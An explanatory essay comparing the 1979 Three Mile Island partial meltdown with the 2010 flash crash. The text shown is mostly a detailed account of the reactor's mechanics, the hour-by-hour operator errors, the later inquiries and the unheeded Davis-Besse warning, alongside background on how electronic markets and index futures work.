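# Three Mile Island and the 2010 Flash Crash: Two Failures of Complex Systems That Could Have Been Far Worse

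## How a reactor is cooled and how an electronic market trades

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the flow that was replacing it. In its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, ranks this as the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. Yet almost all the radioactive material stayed inside the plant, and the commission reports no detectable effect on anyone's health. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, a one-page summary for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, classifies the accident as a "Near Miss", with no deaths, no injuries and a cost of $973 million. A near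 miss here means an event that did little harm but would have done much more under slightly different conditions.

On 6 May 2010 US share prices, already down on bad news about European government debt, fell more than 5 percent further in a few minutes and then climbed back almost as fast. A few shares briefly traded for a cent. Two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares, together investigated what soon became known as the flash crash. Their staffs' first account, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), described the speed and scope of the fall and rebound as unprecedented. People remember the crash as a near miss because prices recovered the same afternoon, before the fall could spread further.

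### The reactor

Nuclear and coal-fired power stations both make electricity by boiling water into steam, which spins a turbine connected to a generator. In a reactor, the heat comes from fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Neutrons from one split atom go on to split others, which keeps the chain reaction going. The fuel consists of ceramic pellets inside metal tubes about 12 feet long, according to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts (R-100) Training Course* (2017). These tubes, called cladding, are made of a zirconium alloy. Water flows upward between them and carries the heat away. Operators can stop the chain reaction by dropping control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core.

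Three Mile Island had pressurized water reactors, one of the two types in commercial use in the United States. Each has two separate loops of water. The primary loop runs through the core at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps the water liquid even above 300 °C. This water then flows through thin metal tubes inside large vessels called steam generators, and pumps return it to the core. Heat passes through the tube walls into the water of the secondary loop, but the two waters never mix. The secondary water is at lower pressure, so it boils. Its steam drives the turbine and turns back to water in a condenser, and feedwater pumps return the water to the steam generators.

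The steam generator therefore makes steam for the turbine and, in doing so, cools the reactor. John Kemeny, the mathematician who chaired the presidential commission on the accident, called this a dual function in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An Extremely Small Malfunction and Then Something Terrible Happened* (1979). If the feedwater stops, the plant stops generating electricity and loses its normal means of cooling at the same moment, so it also has separate emergency feedwater pumps.

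Water expands as it heats, so in a closed loop completely filled with water, even a small temperature change would cause a large swing in pressure. The pressurizer prevents this. It is a tall tank connected to the primary loop, with water at the bottom and a cushion of steam above. When pressure drops, electric heaters in the tank boil some of the water to raise it again. When pressure climbs, a spray of cooler water condenses some of the steam to bring it down.

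Operators at Three Mile Island also used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water covered the core, because no instrument showed this, according to an older edition of the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The inference is reasonable as long as liquid fills the rest of the loop. If steam forms elsewhere, such as in the reactor vessel, it can push water up into the pressurizer, making the level there high while the core is running short of water.

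The pilot-operated relief valve, or PORV, sits on top of the pressurizer. "Pilot-operated" means that a small valve, worked by an electrical signal, controls the large one. If the steam generators stop removing heat, the primary water warms and expands, and the pressure rises past what the spray can handle. The relief valve then opens to let steam out into a drain tank, and it should close once the pressure has fallen. If it sticks open, operators can shut a second valve in the same pipe, called the block valve. Until they do, the plant is in a loss-of-coolant accident, in which cooling water escapes from the reactor system faster than it is replaced.

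When pressure in the primary loop falls below a set point, the emergency cooling system automatically starts high-pressure injection pumps, which force in cold water from a large storage tank. The water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the chain reaction shut down. If a big pipe broke and the pressure collapsed, other tanks and pumps would supply far more water at low pressure. Operators can throttle the injection pumps by hand to prevent water from completely filling the pressurizer and squeezing out the steam cushion that steadies the pressure.

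To reach the open air, radioactive material from the fuel would have to get through the cladding, then the steel vessel and piping of the primary loop, and finally the containment. The containment is a thick sealed building around the reactor, meant to hold the material if everything inside it fails. A relief valve that sticks open is in effect a hole in the primary loop, which leaves only the cladding and the containment as barriers.

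### Why the reactor needs cooling after it has shut down

Cooling matters so much because a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Fission leaves behind smaller atoms, called fission products, many of which are unstable. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) explains that control rods stop fission, but nothing the operators do can stop these atoms from decaying and giving off heat, which is called decay heat.

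Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts decay heat at roughly 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power immediately after shutdown, falling to about 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day, and then much more slowly. It remains significant for weeks. The damaged unit at Three Mile Island could produce about 2,770 megawatts of heat at full power. On those percentages, it would still have been giving off nearly 200 megawatts just after shutdown, 55 an hour later and 28 after a day. Fifty-five megawatts can boil away about 24 litres of water a second if the water is already at boiling point and at atmospheric pressure.

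Operators or automatic systems therefore have to keep water moving past the fuel long after the reactor shuts down. If the water level drops below the top of the core, steam cools the exposed fuel far less well than water did. The fuel heats up until its cladding bursts and, at higher temperatures, its pellets begin to melt. Operators cannot turn off the heat at its source, so their only remedy is to restore the cooling.

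### The market

An electronic exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the buy and sell orders waiting at each price. Offers to buy are called bids. A share has no official price, and the "price" people quote is usually that of the last trade. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept and waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order sets no price and trades immediately with the best orders in the book.

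Suppose, using figures from the CFTC and SEC, that buyers have posted bids for 500 shares at $10.00, 1,500 at $9.99 and 5,000 at $9.97. A market order to sell 1,000 shares takes all of the top bid and a third of the next, so the seller still gets close to $10.00 a share. A market order to sell 8,000 uses up all three bids, and its last 1,000 shares sell at whatever lower prices remain in the book. Some exchanges had guarded against this by 2010. BATS, one of the newer ones, cancelled any part of a market order that would trade more than 50 cents or 5 percent (whichever was greater) away from the best price when the order arrived. On exchanges without such a limit, a market order could in principle keep filling at lower and lower prices until it reached the lowest bid in the book.

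A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Investors use it to limit their losses. The most common kind becomes a market order at that level. When few buy orders are waiting, one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop-loss order.

Liquidity protects a seller. It is the ease with which something can be bought or sold in quantity without moving its price much, and it has no single measure. The regulators' staffs looked at the spread, which is the gap between the best bid and the best offer to sell, and at depth, which is the quantity waiting at each price. They also looked at trading volume, but heavy volume can mean either that buyers are plentiful or that sellers are using up the best bids and trading at much lower ones.

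Investors can buy or sell exposure to the whole stock market through index futures, without trading individual shares. A futures contract fixes today the price of something for a later date. An index future does this for the value of a share index, and the parties settle in cash. A pension fund that fears a fall can sell index futures and keep its shares; if the market drops, the gain on the futures offsets the loss on the shares. The most heavily traded index future was the E-mini, an electronic contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $50,000 in May 2010, according to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*. Around 2.1 million contracts, worth more than $100 billion, changed hands on an average day in April 2010. *The Flash Crash* also cites research by Joel Hasbrouck showing that the E-mini contributed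 more to setting the level of the market than any other product based on US share indexes, and news tended to affect its price first.

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) offers another way to trade many shares at once. It holds a basket of securities and trades like a share. One such fund, SPY, follows the same S&P 500 index as the E-mini. Ordinary investors can only trade ETF shares among themselves, but certain large firms can also give the fund a basket of the underlying securities in exchange for a block of ETF shares, typically 50,000, or do the reverse. If the ETF becomes cheaper than its basket, these firms can buy ETF shares, exchange them for the underlying securities and sell those at a higher price. This normally keeps the two prices close together, but it depends on the firms being able to value and trade the basket.

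The E-mini traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, while shares traded in many places. Congress had chosen competition among linked trading venues over a single dominant exchange, and rules the SEC adopted in 2005 barred any venue from trading at a worse price than one immediately available elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 79.1 percent in 2005 to 25.1 percent in 2009. By then trading was spread across several exchanges, about 32 "dark pools" that did not show their orders to the public, and more than 200 brokers who matched customers' trades in-house. Software routed orders among them, and some exchanges responded in under a thousandth of a second.

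Emergency rules differed between venues. When a share's price moved sharply, the New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in it by switching from automatic to manual for anything from a fraction of a second to a minute or more, while other venues were free to keep trading it. An exchange could also stop sending orders to a rival that repeatedly took longer than a second to reply.

Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same instant, so someone has to buy from those who want to sell now and sell a little later to those who want to buy. On the floor of the New York exchange, specialists had done this work, with a formal duty to help keep the market orderly. By 2010, high-frequency traders had taken over much of it. These are firms whose computers trade very often and very fast, and hold positions only briefly. A single firm might make more than a million trades a day, and estimates often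 attributed half or more of all US share trading to such firms. They competed so hard on speed that even a safety check in the code was a disadvantage, because, as the CFTC and SEC note, every check and filter slows the program down.

Some of these firms registered with an exchange as market makers, which obliged them to keep offering both to buy and to sell. Many did not, and in the E-mini nobody had any such obligation. Even where the obligation existed, it was weak, because the rules generally did not limit the prices a market maker could quote. A market maker that wanted to withdraw could post a stub quote, such as an offer to buy at one cent, which satisfied the rule but was never meant to trade. Liquidity in 2010 was abundant on ordinary days, but for the most part its suppliers could withdraw it whenever they liked.

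Arbitrage links all these markets. An arbitrageur buys something where it is cheap and sells the same thing, or a near equivalent, where it is more expensive. Suppose the S&P 500 shares stand at 1,100 points and heavy selling has pushed the E-mini down to 1,095. An arbitrageur buys one E-mini contract, sells $55,000 worth of the shares or of SPY, and (ignoring interest and dividends) stands to make 5 points, or $250, when the prices converge. Thousands of such trades push the future up and the shares down until the gap closes. In calm markets this is useful because it keeps prices consistent across markets.

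Arbitrageurs who buy futures in Chicago and sell shares in New York transfer the selling pressure from the futures market to the shares. None of the traders involved needs an opinion about the companies whose shares are falling. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, described this transfer as the way a shock in one market became widespread disruption within minutes.

### Complexity and coupling

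Much of the later argument about both events uses two terms from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who discusses them in *Accidents, Normal* and elsewhere. One is interactive complexity, which means that a system's parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not expect and cannot easily see. A university, with its many departments, courses and committees, is interactively complex, but a delay or a substitute teacher can usually fix the problems that arise.

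A system is tightly coupled when its steps follow one another so quickly and rigidly that there is little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading. A dam is tightly coupled because once one part gives way, nobody can isolate the damage, and other parts fail with it.

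## The accident at Three Mile Island, hour by hour

In the early hours of Wednesday 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was running at 97 percent power. William Zewe supervised the shift for both of the site's reactors, Fred Scheimann was the foreman for Unit 2, and Edward Frederick and Craig Faust worked its control panels. All four later gave their accounts to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which Kemeny chaired. The commission also had an unusually good record of the plant's behaviour, because Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had installed a data recorder for the start-up period and never removed it.

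### The first eight minutes

Scheimann was overseeing work on a polisher, one of the machines that remove dissolved minerals from the feedwater. His crew was using air and water to break up a clog in one of its pipes. Water had leaked through a faulty valve into the air lines that open and close the polishers' valves. The leak probably shut those valves and stopped the feedwater pumps. The same leak had occurred at least twice before. The first pump stopped 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m., according to the President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. Kemeny, writing in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, called this first malfunction "extremely small and unimportant".

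Without feedwater there would soon be no steam, so the safety system shut down the turbine within two seconds. The primary water, no longer losing its heat, expanded into the pressurizer and squeezed the steam at the top. Pressure rose from its normal 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi) to 2,255, and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Up to this point the plant had worked as designed.

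The relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, when the pressure had fallen back to 2,205 psi, but it stayed open. A light on the control panel indicated only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The light would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or jammed open, and no other light on the panel showed the valve's position.

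Meanwhile, three emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, and at 14 seconds an operator noted that they were running. He did not notice two lights showing that a valve was closed on each of the two pipes from the pumps to the steam generators. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other. With no water reaching them, the steam generators boiled dry in about a minute and 45 seconds.

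Eight minutes into the accident, Faust found the closed valves and opened them. They had been shut for a test two days earlier. The most likely explanation may be that nobody reopened them after the test, but the President's Commission could not rule out that someone had closed them by mistake later. The Commission concluded that the lack of feedwater did not significantly affect the outcome, though it added to the operators' confusion as they looked for the main problem.

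The decision that did affect the outcome, to cut the flow of emergency water into the primary loop, came before Faust's discovery. Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure had automatically started two high-pressure injection pumps, which together forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the loop. The water level in the pressurizer was already rising and continued to rise. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, Frederick shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

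Frederick told the commission that the rising level had made him think that too much water was being injected and that the system was about to go "solid", meaning completely full of water. Operators had learned to avoid this because they feared losing control of the pressure and damaging the system. The reactor was actually losing water, but the crew believed it had too much and even began draining the loop through the let-down system, the piping that normally removes some water for treatment.

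### Why the pressurizer filled while the reactor emptied

At first the level rose for ordinary reasons. The operators had turned on a pump at 13 seconds to make up for the primary water shrinking as it cooled, and by 48 seconds the pump was adding more water than the open valve let out. Then the steam generators boiled dry, and the primary water warmed up and expanded again.

After about five and a half minutes, the open valve had let the pressure fall so far that water in the reactor itself began to boil. At such pressures, steam takes up roughly fifteen to twenty times as much room as the water it came from, so the bubbles forming around the fuel pushed liquid out of the reactor, much of it up into the pressurizer.

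The position of the leak made this worse. If a pipe had broken lower in the loop, the pressurizer would normally have drained, and its falling level would have warned the operators. Here the hole was at the top of the pressurizer, so water and steam leaving the loop had to pass through the tank whose level the operators were watching. The tank could hold about 11,000 gallons, roughly an eighth of the primary system. The operators were using its level to judge how much water was in the rest of the system, but this leak kept the tank full while the rest lost water.

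The pressure reading conflicted with the high water level shown in the pressurizer. The pumps had been adding water, which should have raised the pressure in a sealed loop, but the pressure was falling and the temperature of the primary water had stopped changing. The President's Commission held that this combination should have clearly alerted the crew to a loss-of-coolant accident. George Kunder, the technical superintendent, who arrived at about 4:45, told the Commission that he had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure. The crew had never seen this either, in running the plant or in simulator training, and they acted on the level reading.

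In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped through the relief valve and the let-down pipe, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The injection pumps would have supplied about three times that rate, but after the operators throttled them, they supplied less than a third of what was being lost. The President's Commission found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not cut back the injection, even with the relief valve stuck open.

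### Signs of a leak, 4:08 to 5:41 a.m.

The pipe that carried steam from the relief valve to its drain tank had a thermometer. One emergency procedure gave 200 °F (93 °C) as the sign of an open valve, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130 °F (54 °C). Zewe remembered readings of around 230 °F that morning, and the recorded data reached 285 °F (141 °C). He attributed the high readings to heat left over from when the valve had opened as it should.

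Zewe had some reason to think so. The relief valve or one of its neighbours had been leaking slightly for some time, and he had seen the pipe near or slightly above 200 °F on ordinary days. The crew had become used to a warm pipe, so they discounted the reading that could most directly have shown them that the light was misleading.

There were also signs of the leak in the containment building. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump, the pit where leaks collect, because the drain tank had overflowed. Four minutes later the tank's safety disc burst under excess pressure, as designed, and released more water. As the temperature and pressure of the air in the building rose, the operators turned on the cooling equipment and fans, but they did not conclude that hot primary water was escaping.

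At about 4:20 the neutron detectors showed a higher count than normal. The chain reaction had stopped, so the operators could not readily explain the reading. The count was high because steam was displacing water that would normally have blocked some of the neutrons before they reached the detectors.

Frederick then took a call from the neighbouring auxiliary building, which houses pumps and tanks, reporting more than six feet of water in the containment sump. He checked the control room computer, which gave the same figure. He did not know where the water came from and did not want to pump possibly radioactive water out of the containment, so he recommended stopping the sump pumps. They stopped at about 4:39. By then as much as 8,000 gallons of slightly radioactive water may have reached the auxiliary building.

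More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Faust told the President's Commission, "I would have liked to thrown away the alarm panel." The commission also noted that the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed, and that some important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

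Shortly after 5:00, the four large reactor coolant pumps, which drive water around the primary loop, began to shake violently because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. The operators correctly saw a danger to the pumps and pipes, but they did not take the shaking as a sign that water in the reactor was boiling. Following their training, they turned off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41.

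While the pumps ran, they pushed enough of the mixture of steam and water past the fuel to keep it from overheating. Once they stopped, the steam and water separated. The operators hoped for natural circulation, in which hot water rises out of the core, loses its heat in the steam generators and sinks back. But steam had collected in the high bends of the pipes leading to the generators and blocked the flow. The remaining water settled in the bottom of the vessel and began to boil away.

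### The core uncovered, 6:00 to 7:20 a.m.

By about 6:00 gas pressure had burst the cladding of at least a few fuel rods, and radiation alarms were sounding inside the containment. The top of the core was now above the water. At roughly 2,200 °F (1,200 °C), zirconium in the cladding reacts with steam:

Zr + 2 H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2 H₂

The reaction turns the metal into a brittle oxide, releases hydrogen and produces more heat, which speeds up the damage. Some of the hydrogen escaped through the open relief valve into the containment, and some stayed in the reactor. Neither the operators nor the engineers advising them expected so much hydrogen.

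Shortly after 6:00, Kunder joined a conference call with Leland Rogers, Babcock & Wilcox's site representative, and two managers of Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant. Rogers recalled asking whether anyone had closed the block valve. Kunder sent someone to find out and soon learned that it was shut.

The operators closed it at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened. It is uncertain whether Rogers's question prompted them. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the valve, but also that he and his colleagues closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

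Closing the valve stopped the leak, and the pressure began to rise, but the lost water had not been replaced. For reasons the President's Commission could not explain, nearly another hour passed before anyone turned the injection pumps up again. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been uncovered, and later calculations put parts of it at 3,500 to 4,000 °F (about 1,900 to 2,200 °C) or more. At 6:54 the operators restarted one of the coolant pumps, but they stopped it after 19 minutes because it was shaking too much.

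By now the staff had concluded from the radiation readings that this was more than an ordinary shutdown. A technician walking through the auxiliary building with a portable detector found up to one rem an hour. The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a few hundred rem received at once can kill a person. Shortly before 7:00 Kunder and Zewe declared a site emergency, and Gary Miller, the station manager, arrived a few minutes later to take command.

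At 7:20 a monitor near the top of the containment read 8 rem an hour. It sat behind lead that was supposed to reduce the radiation a hundredfold, so the staff estimated that the true level inside the building was about 800 rem an hour. At almost the same time, the operators turned up the injection pumps, but they kept them at high flow for only 18 minutes.

Miller soon raised the alert to a general emergency. The plant's first call to the NRC's regional office had reached an answering service, which phoned the duty officer and the deputy director at home, but both were driving to work. The NRC learned of the accident when the office opened at 7:45.

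### The hydrogen burn and the return of forced cooling

For the rest of the morning, the people in the control room did not accept how badly the core had overheated. Electrical thermometers called thermocouples measured the temperature just above the fuel, but the computer printed question marks for anything above 700 °F (370 °C). Technicians measured some of the thermocouples directly and found a few above 2,000 °F. Others gave implausibly low figures, so Miller and his advisers distrusted the whole set, although the high readings were closer to the truth than they thought.

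The crew first raised the pressure, hoping to condense the steam that was blocking the loop, but this failed because the steam was mixed with hydrogen, which could not condense. Late in the morning they opened the block valve to lower the pressure so that the low-pressure emergency systems could take over. The pressure never fell far enough for those systems to cool the core steadily, but the attempt sent more hydrogen through the relief valve into the containment, where there was plenty of air for it to burn.

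At 1:50 p.m., people in the control room heard a thud. The containment pressure recorder showed a sharp spike, and water sprays inside the building came on automatically. The staff thought the thud was a ventilation damper slamming and the spike was an electrical fault, and they turned the sprays off within minutes.

The hydrogen in the containment had ignited. The President's Commission, which left open whether this was a burn or an explosion, put the pressure rise at 28 psi, in a building designed to withstand 60. During licensing, the utility and the NRC had agreed that even if a large pipe broke, hydrogen in the containment would not be significant for weeks. At Three Mile Island it ignited within ten hours, after a leak through a single small valve. More than a day passed before engineers reviewing the pressure record realized what had happened.

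In the late afternoon the crew changed strategy again, closing off the relief path and pumping in water to raise the pressure. This compressed the trapped gas enough for water to move around the loop. At 7:50 p.m. they started one of the coolant pumps, and this time it kept running. It drove water through the damaged core and on to a steam generator, giving the plant a dependable way to remove decay heat nearly 16 hours after the feedwater stopped.

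### The misread radiation reading of 30 March

Thursday was calmer, and officials spoke as if the danger to the public had passed. The trouble on Friday began with the let-down system, which was carrying primary water with radioactive gas dissolved in it to a tank in the auxiliary building. The water lost pressure on the way, so the gas bubbled out, as it does when a bottle of soda water is opened, and pressure built up in the tank.

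On Friday morning the operators vented the tank into a pipe that should have taken the gas to storage, though they knew the pipe leaked. Some of the gas escaped into the building and then out through the plant's stack. A helicopter crew directly above the stack measured radiation of 1,200 millirem an hour.

At the NRC's headquarters near Washington, staff had just calculated the radiation dose people on the ground might receive if the plant's gas storage tanks were releasing their contents. By coincidence, their answer was 1,200 millirem an hour, the same as the helicopter reading. When that reading arrived without a clear account of where the crew had taken it, it seemed to confirm the calculation, and the staff inferred a large uncontrolled release at ground level beyond the fence. The operators had in fact vented the tank deliberately, and radiation on the ground was far lower because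 the gas thinned out as it drifted from the stack.

An NRC official telephoned Pennsylvania's emergency agency and recommended evacuating the area. The state's radiation specialists, who were in touch with the plant, saw no need to evacuate. Given this conflicting advice, Governor Richard Thornburgh called the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie. Thornburgh first asked people within 10 miles to stay indoors. He spoke with Hendrie again and, shortly after noon, advised pregnant women and families with preschool children to leave the area within 5 miles of the plant. He also closed the schools there.

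By then both men knew that headquarters had misread the morning's reading. The NRC's backgrounder describes the advice as a precaution for those most vulnerable to radiation, which the two men agreed on as uncertainty about the reactor's condition grew. That was a reasonable ground for caution, though few residents could have distinguished it from the earlier false alarm. A later survey for the NRC estimated that about 144,000 people living within 15 miles left their homes for a time, many times the number the advice covered.

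Some of the alarm came from *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near accident at a fictional reactor in California, which had opened in more than 600 American cinemas on 16 March. Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) recounts a scene in which a physicist warns that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" uninhabitable. Walker, the NRC's historian, who grew up about twenty miles from the site, gives more weight to conflicting statements from the authorities and sometimes exaggerated press reports. He thinks the residents had good cause for alarm.

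### The hydrogen bubble, 30 March to 1 April

On Friday the public also learned that a bubble of gas, mostly hydrogen, had collected under the domed top of the reactor vessel. Engineers estimated its size at about 1,000 cubic feet from the amount of water needed to raise the pressure in the loop by a given step. Gas compresses far more than water, so the more gas the loop contains, the more water each step requires.

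Their first worry was that the gas bubble would expand and uncover the fuel again. To cool the plant down fully, the operators would have to reduce the pressure, and gas expands as pressure falls. At constant temperature, a bubble that fills 1,000 cubic feet at 1,000 psi would fill 10,000 cubic feet at 100 psi. Long before it reached that size, it could force water away from the core.

Over the weekend, concern shifted to a more frightening possibility, that the hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel could explode. Hydrogen cannot burn without oxygen, and the vessel had held almost none, but intense radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC engineer, and the experts he consulted feared that oxygen was building up in the bubble and would make it explosive within days. According to the NRC's backgrounder, they feared an explosion might rupture the vessel, drop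 the core into the containment building and perhaps breach the building. On Saturday evening a news agency reported that the bubble could explode, and the fear spread through the surrounding towns.

The calculation had left out the reverse reaction. Under radiation, hydrogen and oxygen dissolved in the water also recombine, and when there is a great excess of hydrogen, they recombine about as fast as the oxygen forms. The vessel held so much hydrogen that oxygen could not accumulate. Operators of pressurized water reactors routinely add hydrogen to the primary water to prevent oxygen from building up.

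Victor Stello, an NRC engineer at the site, argued to his colleague Mattson that the hydrogen bubble could not explode. They were still disagreeing on Sunday 1 April, when President Jimmy Carter flew in to tour the plant. Later that day the NRC's specialists concluded that the bubble could not burn or explode. Only the hydrogen that had escaped into the containment's air could burn, and it had already burned on Wednesday afternoon.

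The bubble was also shrinking. The operators had been removing gas from the primary water through the let-down system and the pressurizer, which allowed more of the bubble to dissolve into the water. By Monday little of it remained. Thornburgh withdrew his advice to pregnant women and families with small children on 9 April.

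## Why the accident happened and what the nuclear industry changed

Before 1979, American reactor designers and regulators concentrated on one accident, a sudden break in the largest pipe of the primary loop, which would empty the reactor in less than a minute. To get a licence, a utility had to show by calculation that the emergency cooling system would keep the fuel from overheating after such a break. Engineers generally assumed that a system able to handle the largest leak could handle any smaller one.

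They were right about the equipment, but their assumption didn't account for the operators. The injection pumps at Three Mile Island could supply far more water than the plant was losing. Nobody would have time to act after a large break, so designers made the response automatic. A small leak can go on for hours, which gives operators time to misjudge it and cut back the pumps that are protecting the core. Kemeny's commission thought the industry had badly neglected this kind of accident, and pointed out that combinations of small failures are much more likely than a break in a main pipe.

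The licensing rules encouraged the neglect. They required designers to assume that one safety component would fail besides whatever started the accident, but at Three Mile Island several things went wrong together. The rules also separated "safety-related" equipment, which the NRC reviewed closely, from everything else. The commission found that the relief valve did not count as safety-related because it had a block valve behind it, and that the block valve did not count because it had the relief valve in front of it.

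### The dispute over operator error

By the summer of 1979, Metropolitan Edison was showing visitors a film that blamed the accident on "a complex combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures". Time's *Human error is to blame* contrasted the film with the newly reported findings of a four-month investigation by the NRC's staff, which blamed human error. Neither party was neutral, since the utility had trained the operators and run the plant, and the NRC had licensed both.

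Kemeny's commission reported in October. It agreed with the NRC's staff that the operators' actions were the main reason a minor incident became a serious accident. It then asked why licensed operators had acted as they did, and directed most of its criticism at other people.

The operators' training met the NRC's standard, and candidates from Three Mile Island scored above the national average in its licensing tests, so the standard itself was too low. A candidate could fail the sections on emergency procedures and still pass on the overall average. The Babcock & Wilcox simulator on which crews practised could not reproduce the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell. The written procedures were so confusing that an operator could read them as supporting a cut in the injection.

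The flood of alarms made the diagnosis harder, and so did the control room's instruments. The panels showed temperature and pressure but did not directly indicate when the water was boiling. Water boils at about 650 °F (343 °C) at the normal pressure of 2,155 psi, but at about 545 °F (285 °C) at 1,000 psi. To find out whether the loop held water or steam, an operator had to check both readings against a table of boiling points at different pressures.

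The commission traced all this to the attitude of the industry and the NRC, which had treated safety as a matter of equipment. After years of operation without harm to the public, the belief that the plants were safe enough had become a conviction. The commission concluded that, given these deficiencies, an accident like this one was bound to happen eventually. Perrow also called such accidents inevitable, but he attributed them to causes that better training would not remove.

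The NRC also commissioned an outside inquiry, led by the attorney Mitchell Rogovin, which reported in January 1980. It reached many of the same conclusions and held that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management rather than hardware. Both inquiries recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept all five positions but gave the chairman more power.

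The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, later compared eight investigations in *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*. It reported that most of them attributed the accident to a combination of faulty equipment, poor design, and inadequate training and procedures. The NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but, given its approach to licensing, had not considered most of them important.

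The two camps agreed on more of the facts than they seemed to. Both accepted that the core would have survived if the operators had left the injection pumps alone. "Operator error" is an accurate description, but it implies that the solution was to replace or retrain four men, when there was already good evidence that a different crew would have done the same.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, lost feedwater to a steam generator. The pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and stuck open. The pressurizer level climbed while the pressure fell, and the operators stopped the high-pressure injection. After about twenty minutes they realized the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, and the fuel was unharmed.

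Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor that day. His *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* defends the Three Mile Island crew by arguing that they acted as they had been trained to. He is also defending himself, but his case is useful because two crews at different plants made the same mistake when faced with the same misleading level, which is hard to explain by the failings of individuals.

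Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to look into the event. In November 1977 Kelly proposed that the company give its customers clearer guidance on when to stop injection. A colleague, J. F. Walters, replied that the operators had acted correctly, given their training, and worried that continued injection would fill the system completely with water.

Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, then took up the matter in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978), a memo of 9 February to the licensing manager. He explained that the high level at Davis-Besse had concealed a mixture of water and steam. About 20 to 30 minutes after the operators stopped the pumps, the level collapsed and they had to restart the pumps. Dunn thought it fortunate that the reactor had been at very low power with almost unused fuel, which gives off little decay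 heat. He considered it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that at full power, with fuel that had been in use for longer, the core would have been uncovered and might have been damaged.

Dunn proposed that operators stop high-pressure injection in only two situations:

1. The low-pressure pumps had been supplying more water than the high-pressure pumps could, and had done so steadily for 10 minutes.
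2. The pressure had returned to its normal 2,200 or 2,250 psi, and the water leaving the core was no hotter than its normal 605 or 630 °F (318 or 332 °C).

The second condition works because water at that pressure and temperature must be liquid. Only then does a normal pressurizer level mean that the rest of the loop is full. Dunn's rule would have forbidden what Frederick did at Three Mile Island. He cut back the injection less than five minutes into the accident, when the pressure was far below normal and the low-pressure pumps were supplying no water.

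The memo named ten other people as recipients, and Dunn called the matter "very serious". The staff responsible for sending out the instructions still feared letting the cooling system fill completely with water, and in August 1978 they asked another group in the company to settle the question. By 28 March 1979, 13 months after Dunn's memo, that group had not done so and no operator had received a new instruction. In April 1979, days after the accident, the NRC gave utilities with Babcock & Wilcox reactors an instruction much like Dunn's: keep injection running until the water was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point.

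Others had seen the problem too. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out that a small leak could leave the pressurizer full while the reactor lost water, and his analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. An NRC staff memo of January 1978 warned that the pressurizer level could mislead operators. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had pursued his worries about Davis-Besse for more than a year when he took them to two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

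Dunn described the mistake, its likely result and a remedy, so it is hard to excuse the failure to act by saying that his warning stood out only in hindsight, among many that came to nothing. The objection to his rule was serious, and it was the same fear that led Frederick to throttle the pumps. But no one at Babcock & Wilcox had to decide between the two views by a certain date.

### What automation left to the operators

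At Three Mile Island, automatic systems shut down the turbine and the reactor and started the emergency pumps. People had to work out whether a valve had really closed, how much water the core had and when they could safely stop injecting more. Dunn's memo shows why designers had not automated the decision to stop. The moment when injection can keep up with the heat depends on the pressure, so nobody can set it in advance, and injection may fall behind again later.

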